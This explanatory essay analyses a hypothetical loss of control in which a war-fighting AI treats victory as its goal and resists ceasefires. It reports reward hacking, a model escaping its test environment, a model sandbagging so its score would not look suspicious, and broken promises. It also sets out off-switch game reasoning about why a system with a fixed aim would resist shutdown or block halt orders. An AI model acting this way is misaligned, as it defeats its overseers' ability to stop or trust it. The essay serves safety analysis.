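# The "Terminator" scenario: how a war-fighting superintelligence could come to treat winning a global conflict as its role

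## What the scenario claims, and how it differs from the film

The "Terminator" scenario is a hypothetical way of losing control of advanced AI. A state gives an AI system a war to fight, and the system comes to treat winning as its own purpose and keeps fighting beyond what its commanders authorised. The name comes from James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network turns on the people it was meant to defend.

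The AI in the scenario is usually a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build one, defines the term in much the same way. No single work sets out the whole scenario. Its parts come from research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), wargames that researchers have run with language models, and military policy. Some parts are based on experiments and others only on argument.

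### Skynet

In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains the war. The US military had new defence computers that were connected to everything and trusted to run it all. The network, Skynet, grew far more intelligent, came to see everyone, including people on its own side, as a threat, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) adds the dates. Skynet's manufacturer converts the stealth bombers to fly without crews, and their record is perfect. Congress passes a funding bill, and Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, replacing human decisions in strategic defence. At 2:14 a.m. on 29 August it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then launches missiles at Russia, because the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

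The first two Terminator films give different explanations for Skynet's attack on humanity, as the journalist Matthew Yglesias points out in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. In the 1984 film, someone has presumably told the system to eliminate threats, and it classes everyone as a threat. In the sequel, humans are a threat to the system because it can't achieve anything if they switch it off. Neither explanation involves hatred. The pseudonymous essayist skluug, whose Effective Altruism Forum post prompted Yglesias's, suspects that people who remember a machine that hates humanity are thinking of *The Matrix*.

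The machine doesn't hate people in either the film or the AI safety version, but the safety version also doesn't need it to become self-aware, as it does in the film at 2:14 a.m. The system only has to keep competently doing the job its training shaped it for when its commanders want it to do less or to stop. Patrick Sullivan, a US Army lieutenant colonel, made part of this case in about 2017 in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. He argued that a machine could cause human extinction without malice, either by pursuing a harmless-looking goal in a way nobody foresaw or by protecting itself. Sullivan still wrote of a "sentient" machine, but the argument doesn't require sentience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, defines the relevant capabilities purely by a system's outputs and their effects, with no assumption about consciousness.

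Two other films are arguably closer to the scenario than *The Terminator* is. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, turns on the crew when they discuss shutting it down, since that would put the mission at risk. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer keeps trying to win a game of nuclear war long after the teenager who started it wants to stop. The scenario can also happen on a much smaller scale than in *The Terminator*. It includes a system that continues an offensive for two days after a ceasefire to benefit its own side.

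### How a model gets its aims

Developers build the leading models in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on an enormous amount of text and other data. A language model learns to predict what comes next, and in doing so picks up facts, styles and a good deal about how different kinds of people talk and behave. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller sets of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Automatic grading suits mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. A program can also check the result of a simulated battle, so winning is presumably easy to reward. Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by adding software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps.

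Nobody ever writes a purpose into the model directly. Its objective is whatever its behaviour is directed at, which may differ from what the developers rewarded or the operators ordered. This gap is called misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways it can arise. First, the goal people specify may be a poor proxy for the one they intend. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human graders that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. A military equivalent would be rewarding a model for destroyed targets when the government wants a settlement. Second, in goal misgeneralisation, a model learns a goal that matched the intended one in training but departs from it in new conditions.

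Misalignment is also relative to a particular party. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. In a war, the parties include at least the developer, the commander and the government, and they may intend different things.

Researchers also describe language models in terms of characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of traits, values and style that persists across everything one speaker writes. Someone can be formal at work and casual with friends and still have one persona, provided their values stay the same. *Story Imprinting* (2026) sets out the "persona selection model" of Marks and colleagues, a hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people, fictional characters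 and AIs, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. If the hypothesis is right, one worry is that the Assistant may carry over values from its source material that nobody chose. Another is that the model may not always stay in character, a question that *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats as central to understanding these systems.

A "role" here means a persona with a job, together with the aims and limits that the model takes to belong to it. The limits matter a great deal, because obeying a ceasefire is part of a professional officer's role but not part of the role of a warrior who never surrenders.

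The last part of the scenario is the instrumental goal, which is something useful for almost any aim. An agent with a strong objective will therefore tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference. Researchers usually treat such behaviour as a warning sign. But commanders want a war-fighting system (one that plans or conducts military operations) to secure supplies, keep its servers running under attack and hide its plans from the enemy, so it is harder to notice when the system behaves in similar ways that they don't want.

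### The claim in five links

1. A state gives a very capable AI system a war-fighting job.
2. The system takes winning as its own objective, or as the core of its role, where its commanders meant winning as an instruction they could withdraw.
3. It carries that aim past its authority. It may do so in scope (fronts, weapons or methods that nobody approved), in time (after a ceasefire) or in target (its own overseers, as obstacles).
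4. It has the access to act: weapons, networks, data, permissions.
5. Nobody stops it.

The scenario requires all five links to hold. The first doesn't require the armed forces to build the system. Sullivan expected superintelligence to come out of commercial development, in which case a general-purpose model's character would be largely formed before it began fighting the war.

People remember Skynet for attacking the wrong target. Fighting for too long seems an easier mistake to slip into. A ceasefire changes the orders but not much on the battlefield, where the enemy is still armed and may be using the pause to regroup. A system whose objective is victory would therefore have a respectable military argument for continuing to fight.

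The links correspond fairly well to the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the opportunity. Capability belongs mainly to the first link, propensity to the second and third, and opportunity to the fourth and fifth. Uuk and colleagues point out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that people may also be able to control an unaligned one if their safety measures are good enough. For example, a system could satisfy the second link completely and still do no harm because somebody had kept it away from the weapons.

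Evidence for the propensity is limited. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, and rated the evidence "weakly plausible" overall. This grade describes the strength of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Goal misgeneralisation and self-preservation, the two properties that bear most directly on the second and third links, both received this grade, based on few studies or narrow experiments. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real deployment, and the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier. These findings suggest that the middle of the chain has experimental support in artificial settings but none from a battlefield.

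### What counts as losing control

Definitions of loss of control differ, mainly on whether anyone can get control back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a similar test, "no clear path to regaining control". Uuk and colleagues set a lower bar: developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They also borrow a distinction from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, between a system that follows orders literally and one that works out what the person giving them wants. A machine that is ordered to win and will stop at nothing to do so is obeying literally, but its commander has still lost control of it.

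*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control always belongs to someone at some level, so a brigade commander may have lost control of a system that the defence ministry can still shut down. The definition also allows for people losing control to systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

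When judging a particular system, it is probably best to define loss of control practically, as the point when the people responsible for the system can no longer correct, stop or replace it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts cases by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. War fits this scheme less neatly, because even a brief loss of control can be catastrophic. A system might ignore a ceasefire for only six hours before engineers cut its power, but launch nuclear weapons in the second hour.

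"Loss of control" also has older military meanings. Stix and colleagues found US defence documents that use it for an adversary seizing a weapon, lost or stolen information, and near-accidents in air combat. Anyone searching incident records for precedents will therefore find many cases unrelated to AI.

The scenario is an example of what researchers call active loss of control, in which the system itself acts against oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions, or such opaque ones, that they can no longer intervene in practice. The fifth link may well need some passive loss of control too, since officers who can't follow a campaign plan would have trouble noticing when it no longer matches their intentions.

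### Wars that only look like this one

An AI-run war can become a catastrophe without any of this, and the differences matter because the remedies differ.

A leader may simply want conquest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how such a state could stop every rival AI programme by threat or military action, and how whoever controls the system could stage a "snap coup" at home. In these cases the AI does what its masters want. Philosophers distinguish ASI-enabled warfare, in which a state uses an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to fight for domination, from ASI-directed warfare, in which the superintelligence fights on its own behalf. The "Terminator" scenario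 starts as the first and turns into the second, though "on its own behalf" fits loosely, since the system may still be seeking its state's victory on terms the state no longer sets. An observer might be unable to tell the two apart until the leader first ordered the system to stop fighting.

In a false alarm, the system or its operators act on false information. For example, a sensor registers missiles that don't exist, and the response follows standing orders. Correcting the error in time ends the response. Better information wouldn't help against a system with the wrong objective, because it may already understand the situation perfectly.

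Two obedient systems can also start a war that neither government wants by retaliating against each other as instructed, faster than people can follow. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies such fast interactions as accidental loss of control and reserves "adversarial" for a system that seeks to undermine human control. It proposes circuit breakers for accidental cases and escalating countermeasures for adversarial ones. The distinction is sound and matters for preparation, because a circuit breaker should halt two systems that are following orders, but a system bent on winning has a reason to get around it.

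Real crises could of course mix these. A false alarm might start the war that a misaligned system then refuses to end.

### The quarrel over the name

People already use the label for several different things. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning machines that can make life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. Kellman and Bahr (2026) report in *James Cameron tried to warn us* that "Skynet Day" is shorthand for 22 July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's servers. Both uses differ from the scenario, because Selva's problem can arise without misalignment and the break-in wasn't part of a war. Cameron's own worry is closer to it. According to The A.V. Club, he still sees a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" from joining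 AI to weapons systems, including nuclear ones.

Many people who work on AI risk dislike the comparison to the film. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that stories about robots with a deep loathing for humanity had damaged the field, because listeners conclude that the subject is ridiculous. Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, complained in 2018 that journalists keep illustrating the subject with a Terminator even though nobody serious expects spontaneous malevolence. Some researchers instead doubt the danger itself. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook AI Research, told the BBC that uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was not going to happen. The BBC's case relied on how narrow AI was at the time, when systems played Go and recognised faces, and general-purpose agents have since made that argument outdated.

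skluug replies that the film has the essentials right. AI may become more powerful than people, and it may not share their goals. Telling an audience that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describing something that sounds exactly like it, only confuses them. The essay does concede that the films show a broadly fair fight, which a superintelligence would not offer, so that the truth might be "worse than Terminator". Slow Boring adds a political argument. The third film reveals that destroying Skynet's laboratory only delayed it, and Yglesias finds this realistic, because rival military establishments would go on building such systems for fear of each other.

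One exchange suggests that the scenario is closer to the film than the critics think. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued in an article that an AI disaster would not resemble the film. He based the article on scenarios by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example.

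Vice's *Terminator got the AI takeover wrong* makes a different objection, that fiction assumes an AI will decide to kill people on its own, whereas real systems are whatever their makers want. The first part is a fair criticism of the film. The second is too strong, since developers can't fully predict what training will produce. But the emphasis on the makers fits the scenario rather well, because in it people deliberately shape the system for war and it becomes more warlike than they intended.

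The strongest objection comes from *Against most AI risk analogies*, a forum essay which argues that people mistake analogies for arguments, and that a vivid comparison can suggest a credible model of AI where none exists. That seems right. The name "Terminator" is still a useful introduction to the subject, because the film and the five links both include a defence network with too much access and operators who try to shut it down too late. But it is a poor guide to inspection, because it leads people to look for a sudden awakening and open hostility to humankind, when the system to worry about might show neither and have an excellent service record. The resemblance to the film is also no evidence that any of the links would hold.

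## Examining the objective: how an order to win can become a goal in itself

An inspection naturally starts with the second of the five links, in which the system takes winning as its own objective, because training largely settles the system's objective before any commander gives an order. Developers may score the wrong thing. They may score the right thing and still get a model with a different goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Or the model may learn to pursue the score itself. A system with any of these faults can have a perfect training record, so inspectors can't tell from the record which objective it has.

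### Scoring victory and ignoring restraint

In a simulated battle, restraint is harder to score than victory. Suppose developers award a point for victory and nothing for sparing a power station, keeping to approved weapons or halting on command. A model that follows all these limits earns no more than one that ignores them, and earns less whenever a limit slows it down. Reinforcement learning then favours the less restrained model, even if the software works correctly. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well without achieving what the designers wanted.

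Leading models already engage in reward hacking. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) notes that developers' documents on recent models describe such hacks, which have become more varied and sophisticated as the models have improved. It cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a real-world result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two more cases. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model had obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The Mythos case is probably more worrying for a military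 buyer, since the model also managed how its result would look to an inspector.

A model that wins simulated battles by ignoring limits that weren't part of its score could be very effective in a real war, whereas one that wins them by exploiting a bug in the simulator will be useless.

The best-known military illustration of this is a drone test that never took place. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May 2023, Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a simulated test. In PolitiFact's account, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. Training had reinforced destroying the sites, so when the operator refused permission, the drone attacked the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator. According to Jalopnik's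 *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, Hamilton said the drone next began destroying the communication tower that the operator used to call off its strikes.

Many people shared the story online as news of a real simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces the notice the society added to its website on 2 June. In it, the society said that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run the experiment.

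The story is therefore not evidence that any military system has behaved like this. It is still quite a good thought experiment. Points came from destroying sites, so every refusal kept the drone from earning points, and the trainers forbade one way of avoiding refusals without removing the reason to avoid them. But the story skips some necessary steps. The simulator would have had to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could shoot at, and the drone would have had to shoot at them often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

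Penalties can also fail less visibly than in the story. Hu and colleagues point out that when training penalises cheating flagged by an automated monitor, the model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They propose confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a designated set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then deleting those parameters. In their experiments, this could prevent even cheating that the monitors had missed, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

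### CoinRun

The usual demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses a video game called CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. It is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A level ends when the agent dies, gets the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. The reward is exactly what the designers intended, so the misgeneralisation can't be explained by a badly specified reward.

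*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on game levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin lay at a random spot within reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The paper counts this separately from failures of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. In war, an agent that has the wrong goal but has kept its skills can do far more damage than one that breaks down.

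They also trained a series of agents with some randomly placed coins mixed into the levels, and found that the more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the main result and found that fairly modest variety in coin placement can be enough to teach an agent to seek the coin. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level later found coins placed anywhere.

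A later experiment shows how test scores can mislead. For *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coins around. The agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. When the researchers watched the trained agent play, they saw it move right past the coin unless the coin happened to lie in its way.

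In the military version, the coin is what the government wants and the right-hand wall is victory. The two go together in nearly every training campaign and may first differ when the government accepts a ceasefire. The comparison is imperfect because a CoinRun agent knows only its game, whereas a language model has read about thousands of ceasefires before it fights a simulated battle. It therefore has some idea of what a stop order is for. Whether that knowledge helps depends partly on the character the model has learned to play.

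### Ten thousand campaigns

The way developers score stop orders affects what a model learns, as a small calculation shows. Suppose they train a model on 10,000 simulated campaigns, of which 20 contain a stop order. The model might learn "win unless told to stop", or just "win". Assume both versions fight equally well and earn 1 point in each of the 9,980 campaigns without a stop order. The last column adds a third possibility, a model that works out what the scoring rewards and does that.

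| How the 20 campaigns are set up | "Win unless told to stop" | "Win" | "Do whatever scores best" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from training | 9,980 | 9,980 | 9,980 |
| Stopping scores 1, fighting on scores 0 | 10,000 | 9,980 | 10,000 |
| Stopping scores 0.6, fighting on scores 1 | 9,992 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Without the 20 campaigns, the reward doesn't favor either of the first two versions over the other. Which one the model learns depends on what it had learned earlier, which rule is easier to learn, and luck. The result may be fine, but the developers' scores wouldn't be evidence of that.

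If stopping scores best, training favours obedience, but the whole advantage comes from 0.2% of the campaigns. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, so a model that never halts won't be rewarded for halting. A model that does halt may still learn a narrower rule than the developers wanted. If all 20 stop orders came through the same channel in the same format, "stop when this kind of message arrives" would score just as well as "stop when authorised humans say so".

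A developer could train a model to disobey a ceasefire order without intending to. The developer might sensibly score each campaign by the share of its objectives the model captured, and a ceasefire might tend to arrive when the model has captured about 60% of them. Stopping would then score 0.6 and fighting on would score 1, so training would reward disobedience. Because few campaigns would include a ceasefire order, ignoring those orders would raise the average score by only 8 points in 10,000, which nobody would notice.

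Anyone assessing a system should therefore ask its developers how many stop orders it received in training, how much those orders varied, and how much reward it would have gotten by ignoring them.

### Learning to please the grader

The model in the last column ties for first place in every row. Developers can't put it at a disadvantage by changing how they score the 20 campaigns, because it adapts to whatever scoring they choose. Researchers call this reward seeking. Højmark and colleagues define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its work) and acts on what it believes that grader rewards. A model that earns high rewards without any notion of a grader doesn't count as reward seeking.

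Reward seeking is hard to detect because a model that cares what its developers intend behaves just like a reward seeker whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. So Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. In the simplest tests, the preferences concerned programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy follows its grader against the users' stated wishes, it can't be doing so to please the users.

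As a check, they first applied the method to three models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, though the results were weaker for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the early snapshots to the late ones. Preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

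The researchers also tested honesty by having a model promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then giving it a task that it could finish only with that tool. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. When the documents had taught it the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so the experiment hadn't made it dishonest. The model became honest mainly when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. Results were similar on a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

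A war-fighting system that seeks reward would obey stop orders as long as it believed its grader favoured obedience. In a real war there may be no grader, or the system may suspect that the ceasefire is a test and guess wrongly about what the testers want. Its final aim is reward rather than winning, but if training nearly always rewarded winning, it could reasonably guess that the grader wants it to win.

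Højmark and colleagues also describe a worse variant, in which a model pleases the grader to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding retraining. A system that already aimed to win could obey every stop order in training to keep that aim from being trained away. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues more generally that several motives similar to reward seeking are at least about as plausible as reward seeking itself and carry different risks.

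The evidence is mixed. The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also tested two models that an outside group had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after the relevant training, and found no such effect. Olmo may not be a reward seeker, or the method may have needed more tuning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that they couldn't tell these two explanations apart when a new model shows no effect. Either way, results from one model seem a poor guide to another, and an assessor would have to test the actual system.

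*Physics of RL* presents the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward seeking more likely, based on a toy model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such hypotheses quantitatively.

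If the hypothesis holds for real models, developers face a trade-off, because variety also fixed the CoinRun agents. Varying the campaigns so that the model doesn't simply learn to pursue victory may make it more useful for the model to learn how the scoring works. No one knows how serious this trade-off would be for a real military system.

### Why a fixed aim is a reason to resist

If one of these mistakes leaves a system with a fixed aim of winning, the system has a reason to resist a stop order, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro identified self-preservation as an instrumental goal in 2008, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The system would have a reason to resist even a stop order that left it switched on and undamaged. If it expects a 70% chance of victory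 by fighting on and no chance after a ceasefire, obeying would remove any chance of achieving its aim.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

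Take an attack that a war-fighting system thinks is worth +10 to its commander with probability 0.6, because it would break the enemy's line, and −20 with probability 0.4, because it might wreck peace talks that the system doesn't know about. The options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a commander who judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

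Deferring is much better, because the commander lets the attack go ahead when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who chooses rationally, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for the human.

Now suppose the system is certain that the attack is worth +10. Acting is then worth 10, while deferring is worth 10 if the commander never errs and 9 if the commander wrongly forbids one good attack in ten. So deferring gains nothing and loses value whenever the commander makes a mistake. A system with a fixed aim of winning is always in this position, because it has no reason to treat a stop order as evidence that winning is bad.

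Most cases would fall in between. Suppose the commander makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, whether the attack is good or bad. In the first example, deferring is then worth 6 − 14*e* on average, which is better than switching off if the commander errs less than about 43% of the time. But if the system is 95% sure that the attack is good, acting is worth 8.5 on average and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it should defer only if the commander errs less than about 9.5% of the time.

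A superintelligence could easily estimate that its commanders' error rate is above that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. A superintelligence might see a general in much the same way, and on purely military questions it might be right. But the general may know what the government now wants when the system does not.

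### Objections to the off-switch game

The original analysis of human error assumes, for mathematical convenience, that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution and that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that such assumptions are typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot will do for any pattern of beliefs and human error. The robot's choice depends on just five statistics. The general approach therefore still works, but the original formulas are unreliable for war, where commanders surely make some of their worst mistakes when the stakes are highest.

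Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a more damaging problem themselves. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. A war-fighting system with access to satellite images, intercepted messages and its own government's cables would have many such sources. The incentive to defer also shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes more certain of what the human wants, so a system that had served the same commander for years might have the least reason to defer.

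*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value shouldn't depend on the system's task. In the off-switch game, the robot defers only because of what it believes about the task's value. With "non-Archimedean" utilities, some values outrank any amount of others. If obeying a stop order ranked above winning, no number of expected victories could outweigh it. Such a ranking seems closer to what a government needs from a ceasefire, which has to bind even when the system is sure, perhaps correctly, that one more attack would succeed.

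The game also starts with a robot that already aims to do what is best for the human. It doesn't solve the problem discussed in the rest of this section, which is how to train a system to have that aim.

### Remedies

One remedy is to give the system a war aim with an end condition. "Win" could become "hold the river line until 1 June or until the defence ministry orders a halt, then cease fire and hand over control". A system that really had this objective would gain nothing by fighting on afterwards. The condition has to be achievable, which rules out "until the enemy is no longer a threat", since an enemy with any weapons left is always something of a threat. It also has to be hard to manipulate. If a halt order ends the mission, a system that still values the fighting has a reason to stop the order from being sent or from arriving, as in the story of the drone and the tower. Including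 an end condition in the orders doesn't make it part of the system's objective. Training has to include the condition too, in campaigns where observing it and winning lead to different actions.

Another remedy is to reward the model for obeying stop orders. Training should include many more than 20 of these orders, sent through different channels and worded differently, in campaigns the model is winning as well as ones it is losing. Stopping has to score at least as well as fighting on. But if it scores too well, a model that is losing and expects a score of 0.2 could do better by provoking a stop order and scoring 1 for obeying it. Nate Soares and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in 2015, when they tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave normally. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares's group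 could achieve was an agent that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

There is some evidence that training in good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI researchers tested whether rewarding beneficial traits in one domain, such as health, improves a model's behaviour in others. They added a small share of conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) to the usual reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, The Decoder reports. This is encouraging, but the conversations were about subjects like healthcare, law and engineering, and the benchmarks covered behaviours like deception and flattery. The study did not test whether a model would obey an order to abandon a battle it was winning. A reward-seeking model might also do well on such benchmarks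 without having changed its aims.

A third remedy, suggested by the off-switch game, is to keep the system uncertain about what its commander wants. It is not clear how to do this with a language model, since developers don't write its objective directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, and that making a system defer sacrifices more of its usefulness as the number of actions it has to choose from grows. A military campaign offers an enormous number of actions. Their game also leaves out the effect of delay, and in war an action can lose all its value if the target moves before the commander replies. A force that is losing to an enemy whose systems don't wait for permission will be under strong pressure to make its own system more confident.

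## Examining the role: how training for war can change a model's character

A language model may have read about thousands of ceasefires and still ignore one if it is playing a character who would. An assessor therefore has to examine the role a system has learned, as well as how its developers scored its battles. Training a helpful assistant to fight could also change its character, so that it plays a warrior who wins at any cost. Researchers have shown that narrow training can change a model's character broadly, but they have mostly trained models on insecure code and bad medical advice. Hardly anyone has tried military training.

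### Training examples as evidence

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest account of why training might change a model's character. It treats each training example, a situation paired with a response, as evidence about the Assistant's character. Training on the example makes the Assistant more like whatever sort of character would respond that way. This would explain some odd results. For example, after researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so training on them would make the Assistant more like a person of that time.

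Suppose that before military training, a model assigns odds of 99 to 1 that the character it is playing is a "lawful officer" rather than a "warrior who never surrenders". Developers then train it on exercises in which it presses an attack despite an ambiguous order to hold. If the officer would do this half the time and the warrior always, each example halves the odds. After six examples they are about 1.5 to 1 in the officer's favour, and after seven the warrior is more likely. Examples that both characters would handle alike, such as planning a supply route, don't change the odds. But one further example of halting a winning attack on command, which the officer would do 95% of the time and the warrior 5%, multiplies the odds by 19, to nearly 15 to 1 in the officer's favour.

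Real training is much less tidy than this arithmetic. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of the idea, in which training only updates probabilities over characters, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. Still, the arithmetic suggests looking in the training data for cases where a lawful officer and a fanatic would act differently. Even a million examples of routine staff work wouldn't show which of the two the model is playing, because both would do that work the same way.

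### Insecure code

The best-known evidence that character can shift like this comes from a coding experiment. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI took GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* recounts, the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

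The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. It also rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, which suggests that its self-assessment partly reflected the change.

Owain Evans, who runs Truthful AI, told the 80,000 Hours Podcast in mid-2026 that nobody has a full explanation. His leading guess is that an assistant who is kind and honest about everything except Python would have a very strange personality that hardly ever appears in pretraining text. Generally bad people appear in it all the time, so he thinks training finds that character more easily. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". OpenAI's researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled the misbehaviour.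 According to Marks and colleagues, the same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that the fine-tuning revived an existing character instead of creating a new one.

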